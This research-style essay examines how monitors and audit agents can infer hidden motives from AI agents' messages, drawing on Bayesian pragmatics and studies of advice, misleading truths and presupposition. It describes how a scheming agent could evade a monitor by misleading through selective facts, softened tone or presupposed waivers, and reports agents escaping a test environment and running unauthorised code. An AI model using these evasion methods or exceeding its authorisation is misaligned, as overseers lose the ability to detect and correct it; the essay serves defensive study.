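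Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If the contestant picked it at random, the other four should average 5 inches, which makes the overall average 5.2 and slightly favours "longer". If it is the longest of the five, the others lie between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5, so the overall average is 4. A judge who is certain that the stick is the longest should lean towards "longer" only if it measures more than about 7.7 inches.

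The 723 people in the analysis first looked at an example set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show. Then they played the judge and rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Two-thirds had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw weak evidence, such as the 6-inch stick, they leaned against the contestant's claim, with an average rating of 34.7. The others, who had expected weaker evidence, stayed neutral, with an average of 50.1. An earlier run with 708 people produced the same pattern. One participant explained that "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there".

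People formed these expectations themselves, so another difference between the groups could explain the result, although both groups did about equally well on attention and consistency checks.

The comparison between models is less convincing. In the main rival model, evidence below a certain strength counts against a claim no matter who presents it. Barnett and colleagues compared models using a score that rewards fit and penalises flexibility, where lower is better. Their best model scored −16.4 and the rival −13.3, each with a standard error above 9. The error on the difference may be smaller because both scores come from the same answers, but the support for one model over the other is still weak. An RSA model that ignored people's stated expectations also scored −13.3. The strongest evidence is the split between the two groups, which the rival model does not predict.

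Participants also had information that a monitor may lack. The instructions told them which conclusion each contestant would be paid for. They knew how many sticks there were and how long a stick could be, so they could tell that a 6-inch stick was weak evidence. A monitor reading the release agent's messages may not know what the agent wants or what else it could have said.

### Taking advice from someone with a stake in it

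People often have to judge advice from someone who may benefit if they follow it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber et al. (2010) argue that the main problem with relying on what others say is their interests and honesty, more than their competence. Vigilance is the adjustment of trust to a sender's likely motives and competence. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, built an RSA model of the part that concerns motives. Their speaker values an action a by the listener as follows:

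R(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

R_L is what the listener gains from the action, and R_S is what the speaker gains. The weight λ runs from 0, for a purely selfish speaker, to 1, for a purely altruistic one. The speaker favours utterances that make high-value actions more likely, and the listener infers from the advice how good the action is for them.

Suppose a colleague recommends a credit card. If the colleague gains nothing, the most likely explanation is that the card is good. If the colleague gets $1,000 for each person who signs up, the bonus is enough to explain the recommendation, so the listener learns less about the card. A bonus should matter less if the colleague cares a lot about the listener. In simulations, a listener who was sure the speaker was purely selfish learned nothing from the advice.

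Oktar and colleagues tested these predictions on 77 people. Participants imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending a card, and rated it after learning that the person would receive nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses lowered the ratings, but less so when participants thought the person cared about them. After a stranger's recommendation, ratings could fall below neutral, which the simulations had not allowed for.

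The researchers did not fit the model to those ratings. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) did fit the model to people's ratings, in an experiment with 626 people that added advice from estate agents and doctors. The model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicines. Each figure covers only 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, and the researchers adjusted three parameters to fit the data. In a second experiment, with 555 people, a larger incentive increased trust when the adviser and the listener shared the pay-off. The model predicts this result, which is harder to explain by a simple rule of distrusting anyone with an incentive.

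A company could apply the same reasoning to its agents. The release agent's assurances that an audit is unnecessary deserve less trust if it earns credit for shipping on time than if it earns credit only when a release later proves secure. But participants in these experiments knew the incentive and had a fair idea of how much the adviser cared about them. An agent's official incentives may be on record, but the goals it picked up in training may differ from them.

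People are much worse at spotting dishonesty when they aren't told about a motive. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* describes Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, in which people without special training judged statements correctly 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, partly because they tend to believe what they hear. The comparison is loose, because judging whether a statement is true differs from inferring a goal, but it suggests that the close fit in the credit-card studies depended on information that listeners often lack.

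### True statements that mislead

*Truthfully Misleading* explains why a manipulator might prefer to mislead without lying. Committing firmly to a false claim is persuasive, but it damages the speaker's reputation if someone discovers the deception. A true statement that omits important information commits the speaker to less and still lets the listener draw a false conclusion.

Choosing which facts to report can make them nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose an unsafe release has a 50% chance of passing each of ten security tests, independently of the others. If the release agent picks one test in advance and reports the result, it can truthfully say "It passed a security test" half the time. If it runs all ten and reports only one that passed, it can truthfully say so 99.9% of the time. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studied senders who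 pick verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The experiment confirmed the main qualitative predictions of a formal model of this behaviour.

How much a listener can recover depends on whether they consider that the speaker may be choosing which facts to report. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. They simulated listeners who read a series of such statements. Credulous listeners assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them, so they learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easily misled by persuasive ones. Vigilant listeners allowed for bias and considered what else the speaker could have said. They took longer but recovered the truth more accurately, even when the speaker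 only wanted to persuade.

That delay would matter to a monitor, which might have to decide about a release after reading one message. The results also come from simulated listeners, and people may be less careful. *Falsehoods offer no persuasive advantage over selective facts* tested news-style articles written by language models and found that lies had a large effect on readers' opinions, but no larger than selectively presented facts did.

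Misleading statements are also hard to label. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which a person or an AI tried to influence someone's answer to a question. Of all the features that judges looked for, they agreed least about which statements were true but misleading (kappa = 0.36). This held for both human and AI judges. Persuaders who made such statements were also more likely to succeed, so the statements may have helped.

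Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, so checking for lies would have flagged most of the conversations that contained misleading statements. But an agent that expects a monitor to check its facts has more reason to avoid lies and mislead by choosing which true things to say.

### When the speaker expects suspicion

A speaker can also anticipate the listener's reasoning. In the Stick Contest everyone knew who was biased, so a contestant had little to gain by hiding it. If the bias is secret, the listener has to infer it along with the truth, as in uncertain RSA, and a very strong argument may reveal that the speaker is biased. Barnett and colleagues describe a more sophisticated speaker who weighs how persuasive an utterance is against how biased it will make them seem, and who may therefore hold back the strongest argument. Some participants in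 the Stick Contest seem to have thought this way even though everyone knew the contestants' motives. One advised contestants to "show some variation to gain trust". Adding this speaker to the model improved its score only from −16.4 to −18.3, again with a standard error of about 9, so the data are only a weak test of the idea.

Once strong arguments look suspicious and manipulators switch to mild ones, a listener who realises this should become suspicious of mild arguments, and the speaker can adjust again. The mathematics does not determine how many rounds to include, so the designer of a monitor has to choose. A monitor that reasons one step too few or too many will look for the wrong messages.

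Suppose honest release agents argue forcefully for a faster audit in 10% of their messages on the subject and mildly in the rest. Manipulators, who want the audit skipped, at first argue forcefully in 70% of theirs. A forceful message then has a likelihood ratio of 7 in favour of manipulation, and a mild one has a ratio of 1/3, which is evidence of innocence. If manipulators learn this and copy the honest pattern exactly, both ratios become 1, and the monitor learns nothing from the tone. A monitor still using the old ratios would treat 90% of the manipulators' messages as evidence of innocence.

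A monitor that treats forceful messages as suspicious can still reduce manipulation, because manipulators who soften their tone to avoid detection become less persuasive. If a forceful message gets the audit skipped 60% of the time and a mild one 20%, manipulators succeed 48% of the time with their original mix of messages and 24% after copying the honest agents' mix. The monitor would catch nobody by tone, but it would have halved the manipulators' success rate. This works only if forceful messages were much more effective than mild ones, which might not be true if the audit agent is already willing to skip the audit and needs only a slight hint.

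A little suspicion may even be worse than taking everything at face value. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026) models readers who differ in how many layers of a speaker's intent they can follow. A reader who asks what the speaker wants everyone to think can be more vulnerable to a claim like "everyone knows officials faked the data" than a reader who considers only its literal content. The work is still in progress, and its support comes from simulated readers judging fact-checked claims, so it is only a warning that a monitor that reasons one level deeper could be easier to fool. The monitor's designer would need to test for that.

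### One message, several explanations

Even without a regress, a listener may be unable to tell which kind of speaker produced a message, because different kinds can produce the same words. Barnett and colleagues met a simple version of this identification problem in the Stick Contest. Every stick a contestant can show is true and equally informative, so the speaker's choices depend only on the product of β, the strength of the speaker's bias, and α, the softmax parameter for how carefully the speaker chooses. A careful speaker with a mild bias can therefore make the same choices as a careless speaker with a strong one, so the researchers could estimate the product but not α and β separately.

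A monitor's harder task is to separate bad intentions from honest mistakes. Suppose the release agent writes, "The tests already cover everything the audit checks," and this is false. The agent may want a properly checked release or want the audit skipped, and it may or may not know the statement is false. The table uses invented numbers for the four combinations.

| What the agent wants | What it believes about the statement | Share of agents | Chance of writing it | Probability after reading it |
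|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proper check | False | 80% | 1% | 7% |
| A proper check | True | 12% | 40% | 44% |
| To skip the audit | False | 4% | 60% | 22% |
| To skip the audit | True | 4% | 70% | 26% |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. The probability that the agent wants the audit skipped rises from 8% to 48%. But the probability that it is lying to get the audit skipped is only 22%, and the most likely explanation is an honest mistake.

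Now suppose the monitor's designer overestimates the agents' competence, assuming that only 2% want a proper check and hold the mistaken belief, while 90% want a proper check and know better. The share that wants to skip the audit is still 8%, and the message is the same, but the designer's error about competence raises the probability the monitor assigns to this agent wanting to skip the audit to 75%.

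More messages help only if the different kinds of agent would eventually write different things. Suppose an agent reports every day on whether a security scan was clean, and it reports a clean scan 90% of the time. It might be honest and 90% of scans might be clean, or it might be reversing every result and only 10% might be clean. Both cases would produce the same pattern of reports for as long as the agent kept writing. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) show in *Bayesian Doublespeak* that this can happen even when receivers are rational. In their model, one type of sender reports its private information truthfully and another repeatedly fabricates it, and receivers never fully learn the truth, even from an endless stream of messages. Running one scan independently would settle the question in the example, but content-based oversight does not allow that.

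### Arguing in front of a third party

The models discussed so far have one speaker and one listener, whereas a monitor reads messages addressed to someone else. Message Exchange games are closer to this situation. *Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation* (Asher and Paul, 2018) describes conversation as a game in which players take turns and a third party, the Jury, decides whether each player achieved their aims. The players need not cooperate, but they must make sense to the Jury.

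Their main example is a press conference. Reporters asked Cullen Sheehan, the spokesman for a US senator, whether someone else had bought the senator's suits. Sheehan replied that the senator "has reported every gift he has ever received". A reporter objected that this was not the question, but Sheehan kept repeating the sentence as the questions continued. An honest spokesman might use that sentence to imply that nobody had bought the suits, while a dishonest one might use it to avoid answering.

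Asher and Paul consider two Juries that both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but interpret the same words differently. One starts out undecided about Sheehan's honesty, interprets his repetition as evasion and comes to believe that he is covering something up. The other starts out trusting him, interprets each repetition as an answer and becomes more confident that he is honest.

A monitor could make the second Jury's mistake with an agent it has learned to trust. If it uses that trust to interpret a message, and then treats the interpretation as new evidence that the agent is trustworthy, it counts its prior belief twice. It can avoid this by estimating how likely each type of agent is to write those exact words, as in the audit calculation. Two monitors that agreed on those probabilities might still reach different conclusions, but the same message would always shift their beliefs in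 the same direction.

The theory also covers dog whistles, messages that carry an extra meaning for listeners with certain beliefs. Asher and Paul give the example of the French nationalist politician Marion Le Pen, who said that France, once the eldest daughter of the Church, was becoming the little niece of Islam. Part of the audience heard a racist message about immigration, but others might hear only an odd remark about religious change, so she could deny the racist meaning. The theory suggests that speakers will use more coded language when feedback shows that the audience understands it, and return to plainer language when it doesn't. A monitor could watch for two agents whose messages become more cryptic over time, although colleagues with nothing to hide also develop shorthand.

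Zheng and colleagues adapted the idea of a Jury to real arguments. They argue that RSA is hard to apply to hostile conversations because someone has to specify what each side wants and a witness has to consider the jury as well as the lawyer. So they scored how much each answer helped the witness's side instead of modeling what a witness would say. Their dataset contains 3,325 questions and answers from cross-examinations in three American criminal trials, those of the West Memphis Three, O. J. Simpson and two Enron executives.

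Three annotators labelled about 800 turns. They marked whether each answer helped the witness's side, harmed it, did neither or failed to address the question. They also marked whether it was irrelevant, unclear or implausible, and whether it contradicted earlier testimony. A helpful answer gains fewer points if it is evasive, and a damaging admission loses fewer if the witness makes it indirectly.

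Hostile witnesses broke Grice's maxims more often than a witness questioned by a friendly lawyer, but most of their answers broke none. The size of the difference is uncertain because there was only one friendly witness. The finding still fits the view that an adversary benefits from seeming cooperative. A monitor that looked only for irrelevant or obscure messages would miss an agent that answers clearly but is selective about which facts it gives.

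Annotators agreed moderately well on whether an answer helped or harmed the witness (kappa 0.59), but much less on who was winning (kappa 0.29). The scores predicted an annotator's view of who was winning with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the best language model when asked directly. This comparison favours the scores because the same annotators supplied both the labels the scores were based on and the judgements they predicted. A witness can also win while telling the truth, so judgements about who was winning don't measure whether the witness was honest.

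Zheng and colleagues then gave the annotators' instructions to language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models agreed well with people about which answers were irrelevant or implausible, but such answers were rare, which makes high agreement easier. They did badly at judging whether an answer helped or harmed the witness, with an average kappa of 0.14. Larger models did somewhat better. Versions that reasoned at length generally did no better and were worse at recognising damage.

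In one exchange, a prosecutor asked an expert witness how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He admitted that one had rejected a line of testimony related to his own, then began to explain. A reasoning model first judged the answer damaging, wavered, and then decided that it helped him because he was controlling the damage. It had confused an attempt to limit harm with a benefit. A prompted judge could make the same mistake with an agent that admits to skipping a check and offers a good excuse.

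These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But they were given each witness's role in the trial, which usually shows which outcome the witness's side wants. A monitor often lacks this advantage. For example, the release agent's role shows only what the agent is supposed to want.

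## Whether models act on the motives they can infer

The tests of vigilance described so far used people and simulated listeners. A language model reading a message may misjudge what the sender wants, or it may be able to infer the sender's motive correctly and still act as if it did not matter. A better theory of implied meaning could help a model that misjudges motives, but if the model can already infer them, the designer needs a way to make it use them when it acts.

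This applies to the audit agent as well as the monitor. If the audit agent recognises that the release agent is trying to rush it but still runs the full audit, the hint does no harm.

### Advice from people with something to gain

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a game in which two players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. One player has easier images. The other either receives that player's advice, which may be slanted, or spies on their real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing the second role, moved their estimates further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. Asking them to reason first made them move further towards both.

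The next experiment reused the scenarios that Oktar and colleagues had tested on people, in which an adviser may earn a bonus for a recommendation. Wu and colleagues asked each language model to rate its trust in each adviser, the attractiveness of each bonus and the quality of the product. They put the trust and bonus ratings into Oktar's rational model and correlated its predictions with the product ratings. A high correlation means that a language model's product ratings are consistent with its own trust and bonus ratings, whether or not those are accurate.

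The larger models without built-in reasoning did well, with average correlations from 0.79 to 0.91. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini averaged about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 0.33. R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. A monitor is closer to the second role, because it reads messages addressed to someone else.

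Wu and colleagues then tested three models on real advertising. They took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked the models the same kinds of question about the channel, the sponsorship deal and the product. The table gives ranges across four versions of the task, which varied whether the model reasoned first and whether it judged for itself or for a user.

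| Model | Controlled recommendations | Real sponsorships | Real sponsorships, with a prompt about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The added prompt asked the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, especially its intentions and incentives. It raised the correlation in all twelve combinations of model and task, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. Prompts based on Grice's ideas or on bias helped less. The models could evidently make some use of motives they had not been using, but even with the reminder they scored far lower than on the controlled recommendations.

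Part of the drop may come from the material. A real advertisement describes the product, and a sensible reader would take that description into account, but the rational model includes only trust and incentives. Every speaker was also being paid, so motives probably varied less than in the controlled experiment, which would lower any correlation. Distraction in longer transcripts also seems to lower the correlation. With the prompt about motives, GPT-4o's correlation in one version of the task was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts and zero for the longest. The models are now old, but a monitor that reads long message logs should be tested for the same decline.

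### Following advice that a model can tell is bad

Agents sometimes act against a judgement they have just written down. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO", with a made-up six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had improvised. The first agent treated the post as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

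To study this under controlled conditions, Robinson and colleagues gave six models from 2026 three kinds of task:

- Web navigation (4 tasks): follow links to a safe download of a video game without reaching a virus.
- Online commerce (10 tasks): pick the best of four listings, one of which is a scam.
- Code merging (10 tasks): pick the one proposed change, out of four, that safely fixes a security flaw.

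A separate model, GPT-5, acted as an adviser. It had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead. The agent was told only that an external adviser was making suggestions.

The six models solved 71.2% of tasks on average without an adviser and 91.1% with good advice. With malicious advice they solved 30.6%, which is 40.6 percentage points lower than with no adviser. In online commerce, they solved only 21.7% with malicious advice, slightly worse than picking a listing at random. Claude Opus 4.8 had both the largest fall, from 75% to zero in web navigation, and the smallest, from 70% to 60% in code merging. Such figures for single models are rough, since there were only four navigation tasks.

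The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised actions from −1 (completely against the task's goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Actions recommended by the malicious adviser averaged −0.47, and those from the helpful one averaged +0.54. All six models rated the harmful actions lower on average. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can evaluate advice but trust advisers naively.

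That conclusion needs qualification. Good links in web navigation averaged only +0.05, so the models could barely recognise a good step in that task. They also rated actions, not the adviser's motives, and an honest adviser can recommend a bad listing by mistake. Most importantly, asking for a rating may prompt an evaluation that the model would not otherwise make. The experiment therefore shows that models could judge the advice when asked, but not that they had judged it as bad and then followed it anyway, as the agent in the July incident seems to have done. Asking the question separately should help in either case.

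### A harness that makes the judgement count

Robinson and colleagues built a program around the agent, which they call a vigilance harness, to do this. It puts three questions to a language model in separate contexts, so that the adviser's persuasive wording cannot affect the answers that matter:

- Which action is the adviser recommending?
- How good is that action, on the scale from −1 to 1? The model answers without seeing the advice.
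- What would the agent do by itself? The model again answers without seeing the advice.

The harness keeps a number λ between 0 and 1 for how far it trusts the adviser. It converts the value rating v into two likelihoods, (1 + v)/2 for a benevolent adviser and 1 minus that for a malicious one, and applies Bayes' rule. It then moves λ part of the way towards the result:

λ_new = λ + α × |v| × (posterior − λ)

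The posterior is the probability that the adviser is benevolent, and the researchers set α to 0.5. Suppose trust (λ) starts at 0.5 and the advised action is rated −0.5. The likelihoods are 0.25 for a benevolent adviser and 0.75 for a malicious one, so the posterior is 0.25. New trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.4375. When the adviser and the agent choose differently, the harness follows the adviser only if λ exceeds τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. If the agent succeeds alone 70% of the time, the harness would ignore this advice.

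The researchers compared the harness with a short warning in the agent's instructions that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow it only if it believed the advice was correct. When the advice was malicious, the harness raised success by 36.4 percentage points and the warning by 18.1. When the advice was good, the harness lowered success by 17.2 points and the warning by 15.6.

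| Set-up | Success with malicious advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, no protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Advice with a warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Advice with the harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The last row makes the harness look less impressive. The harness nearly restores the agent's unaided performance, but ignoring all advice would do that too. It keeps fewer than three of the 20 points that good advice can add. On these averages, the harness beats both trusting every adviser and ignoring every adviser only if about 61% to 68% of advisers are benevolent. However, these figures treat all failures as equally bad, and a company might accept losing some good deals to avoid a virus.

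Most of the lost benefit comes from how trust is updated. If trust starts at 0.5, a single update can raise it by at most v²/4, where v is the rating, so trust cannot exceed 0.75 after one update. In online commerce and code merging, the agent makes only one decision, so an agent with a trust threshold τ of 0.7 will follow an adviser against its own choice only when the rating is above about 0.89. The harness might do better over a long relationship, in which a good adviser could earn more trust.

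The harness also depends on accurate ratings. Robinson and colleagues separately tested models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where they were worse at recognising harmful moves. When the advice was malicious, the simple warning worked better than the harness.

A company could use the same design to protect its audit agent. The program would extract "skip the audit" from the release agent's remark, then ask a model that had not seen the remark whether skipping the audit was acceptable. A convincing innocent interpretation of the remark would not help the release agent, because the model would evaluate only the action. But the advisers in these experiments named the option they wanted, in messages like "Merge B". If the release agent only hinted, extracting the action would become the hard part, because the program would again have to infer what the agent meant.

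### Giving way to everyone or only to people who are right

An agent can resist manipulation by ignoring all pushback, without getting better at telling valid corrections from manipulation. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) distinguish general resistance from better judgement using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. A simulated user challenged seven models on questions that each model had answered consistently. The user was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and applied the same kinds of pressure in both cases.

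Let H be the share of cases in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Two numbers then describe the model:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, measures how much more readily the model concedes to correct users than to incorrect ones. Bias, c, measures its overall readiness to concede, and negative values mean it concedes easily.

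When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave way to 61% of those who were right and 7% of those who were wrong (sensitivity d′ = 1.75, response bias c = 0.60). The small model Ministral 3 3B gave way to 88% of those who were right and 62% of those who were wrong (d′ = 0.84, c = −0.72). A test that counted only accepted valid corrections would have ranked Ministral higher, although it was much worse at telling valid challenges from invalid ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96% of the time under every kind of pressure, whether or not the user was right.

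Citations that the models could not verify were particularly effective at getting them to concede. When a user named a textbook without reporting its contents, five of the seven models were more willing to concede than when the user simply disagreed, and four of the seven were worse at telling correct users from incorrect ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real titles could have used them to tell the two apart better. DeepSeek-V3.2 conceded to 97% of incorrect users who cited a source and 93% of correct ones. More forceful wording had little effect, and the two GPT-6 models conceded less often to more forceful statements.

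Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only if a fresh check or a specific argument supported the change. When users claimed authority, this reduced Llama's concessions to incorrect users from 97% to 11%, but also those to correct users from 99% to 38%. Llama became better at distinguishing correct users from incorrect ones, partly because it had previously agreed with nearly everyone. GPT-6 Luna conceded less often but did not get better at making this distinction, and Ministral 3B hardly changed. The warning that Robinson and colleagues tested had a similar effect, gaining 18 points against malicious advisers but losing 16 with good ones. Telling a monitor to be suspicious may likewise produce more flags without making them more accurate.

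The models resisted pressure much better in a second study, where they worked as customer-support agents. Company policy let them change an account's email address only if the system reported that it had verified the user. Five of the seven never made the change without that report, including Llama and DeepSeek, which had readily abandoned correct answers. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the user had claimed authority.

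A difference in tasks may explain why these results differ from those of Robinson's experiments, where malicious advice had a large effect on agents' actions. The support agents had an explicit rule and a system message that settled whether it applied, so they did not need to judge the user's motives. The agents choosing between listings or code changes had to decide how much an adviser's opinion was worth. A company could give its audit agent the easier task by recording every waiver in a system that the release agent can't edit, and telling the audit agent that no message can substitute for an entry there.

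### Accepting what a message takes for granted

A sender can also avoid scrutiny by presupposing a claim instead of asserting it. If the release agent writes, "Since the audit has been waived, can you publish the release?", the question is about publishing, and the waiver appears as settled background. Listeners usually accept such background without comment if it seems plausible, so that the conversation can continue. Philosophers and linguists call this accommodation.

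*Accommodation and epistemic vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses this idea in a pragmatic account of why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Robinson and colleagues cite it for the point that too little vigilance can cause this failure. On this view, a model that goes along with a false assumption is doing what a cooperative listener normally does, in a situation that calls for more care.

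*Hey, wait a minute* (Kim and Misra, 2025) provides some evidence that models pass over background. It used sentences like "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous", where the fame is the main point and the pasta is an aside. Ten models wrote replies to each half separately, and the researchers then measured how probable each reply was after the full sentence. Replies about the main point were more probable. This preference was weaker for "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", where neither half is an aside, so it was not only due to the fame coming last.

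Models trained to follow instructions favored replies to the main point more strongly than versions without that training. Starting the reply with "Hey, wait a minute", a phrase people use to object to background information, weakened this preference. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and an aside is not quite the same as a presupposition. The study measured which replies were likely, not what the models accepted as true. Still, an assistant that habitually answers the main point could easily publish the release without checking the waiver.

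Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether models challenge false assumptions in queries. They turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries that presupposed the claim with five levels of strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting it. Models that reasoned first were 2 to 11 points more accurate overall than versions that did not, but they still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. The range rose to 37% to 70% when the query demanded a supporting article, though some of those failures may reflect obedience to the writing request.

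The researchers read 240 cases in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before answering. In 43%, the model chose supportive facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence in its reasoning. The models seem to have had doubts in these cases and not acted on them. But factual errors in the reasoning were also common, so poor knowledge contributed as well.

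Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that the model infers what the user believes from a presupposition, then treats agreement as what the user wants. If so, the model is using its inference about the user to please them. An audit agent with the same tendency might correctly interpret the release agent's hint and skip the audit in response. Improving only that agent's pragmatic ability would make it more vulnerable to such hints.

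### What a model's probabilities reveal that its answers do not

A prompted judge may also fail to report information that a language model's probabilities contain. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) had the assistant version of Olmo 3 7B answer 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives you $20 too much change. In one condition, Amram used hidden instructions to tell the assistant that it secretly wanted to harm the user, but had no opportunity here and should act helpful, harmless and honest. Amram removed answers that contained suspicious words or that a model judged harmful or odd. The remaining answers looked like ordinary advice.

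Amram scored the answers with the base model, the version of Olmo that had only learned to predict text and had not yet been trained as an assistant. The base model read each question and answer twice, once below a header describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and once below a neutral header. The score is the difference between the two log probabilities:

score = log P(answer | harm header) − log P(answer | neutral header)

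Amram calls this persona-header likelihood evaluation. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio like the one calculated for the audit remark, and the hypotheses are two types of sender. A score of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as probable under the harm header. A base model assigns a probability to any text, so this method does not need the hand-written list of possible messages that the audit calculation used.

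When scores were summed over 30 answers, the method separated the secretly harmful assistant from the ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. Amram gave the same answers to two prompted judges, which also saw both sets of instructions and were asked which assistant wrote each answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, and the assistant version of Olmo, which had written the answers, scored 0.36. The assistant version of Olmo therefore tended to rank the two in the wrong order, although its base model could tell them apart.

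This is the clearest case so far of a language model containing evidence that it does not use when asked for a verdict. The evidence is unusual, though, because the assistant was not hinting at anything in the answers Amram kept, and in separate tests it gave harmful answers no more often than the ordinary assistant. The base model apparently detected slight traces of the instructions in the word choice. Amram did not test whether the method can recover a request the sender wants the reader to notice.

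The AUC from a single answer was only 0.62, so the method provides little evidence about any one remark. The experiments used only models with about 7 billion parameters, and the intentions came from instructions, whereas a real hidden goal might come from training. Someone also has to name the suspected intention in advance. A vaguer header, about an assistant with some hidden intention, picked out the secretly harmful assistant just as well, but it also picked out one whose instructions told it to let its love of owls show. Nearly every agent in a company has special instructions, and Amram concludes that the vague header mostly detects their presence.

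A high score may not indicate a current intention either. Amram trained new copies of the assistant on the filtered answers and gave them no hidden instructions. The copies trained on the secretly harmful assistant's answers were no more harmful than those trained on ordinary answers, but the method still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.94.

The scores also overstate the evidence. When comparing secret harm with no instructions, each unit of the score should have counted for only about a fifth as much, so a score that seemed to indicate odds of 20 to 1 would support odds of less than 2 to 1, before correcting for a constant offset. Amram could fix this by giving the audited model each set of instructions in turn, collecting sample answers and measuring how the scores behaved. Corrections taken from a different model or a different pair of intentions did not work. To apply the method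 to the release agent, a company would need samples from a copy instructed to want the audit skipped. But a copy that is merely told to have a goal may write differently from an agent that acquired the goal in training.

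## Whether a threshold can catch deniable requests without flagging innocent ones

Suppose one release agent in 1,000 wants its audits skipped. In the worked example, such an agent made the audit remark about 76% of the time and an innocent agent made it 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 15. Out of 100,000 agents, 100 want the audit skipped, and about 76 of those make the remark. Of the 99,900 innocent agents, 4,995 also make it. An agent that makes the remark therefore has only about a 1.5% chance of wanting the audit skipped.

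If the agent makes the remark before two releases in a row, the probability rises to about 19%, and to about 78% after three. But only about 44 of the 100 guilty agents would hint three times in a row, so a monitor that waited for a third hint would miss the other 56.

These figures also assume that each remark is independent of the others, given the agent's goal. Suppose instead that 4% of innocent agents habitually make the remark, before 80% of releases, while the rest make it before fewer than 2%. The average is still 5%, but a second or third remark is now mostly evidence that the agent has the habit. The last column of the table covers a company where every innocent agent complains 20% of the time.

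| Remarks in a row | Independent, 5% | A few habitual complainers, 5% on average | Everyone complains, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Two | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Three | 78% | 2% | 5% |

Innocent agents may also share a habit of vagueness because vagueness is useful. In *Adaptive use of vagueness to coordinate joint action*, Yu and Thompson note that "Let's share the load" is a poor way to divide housework unless the house is very large. People in their experiment chose vague plans selectively, when flexibility was worth more than the certainty a bad plan would offer. Agents facing the same kind of problem may therefore become vague at the same time. To estimate the innocent rate correctly, a monitor has to compare the release agent with similar agents in similar circumstances.

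The prior matters just as much. If one agent in 100 wanted the audit skipped, a single remark would raise the probability to 13%. A company can't learn the prior from flagged messages alone. It would have to investigate a random sample of releases, including unflagged ones. If the rate were one in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 would contain about five cases.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let M be the company's loss when the monitor misses a guilty agent, F its loss when the monitor flags an innocent one, and p the probability that the agent is guilty. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected loss from staying silent is larger than the expected loss from flagging:

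p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

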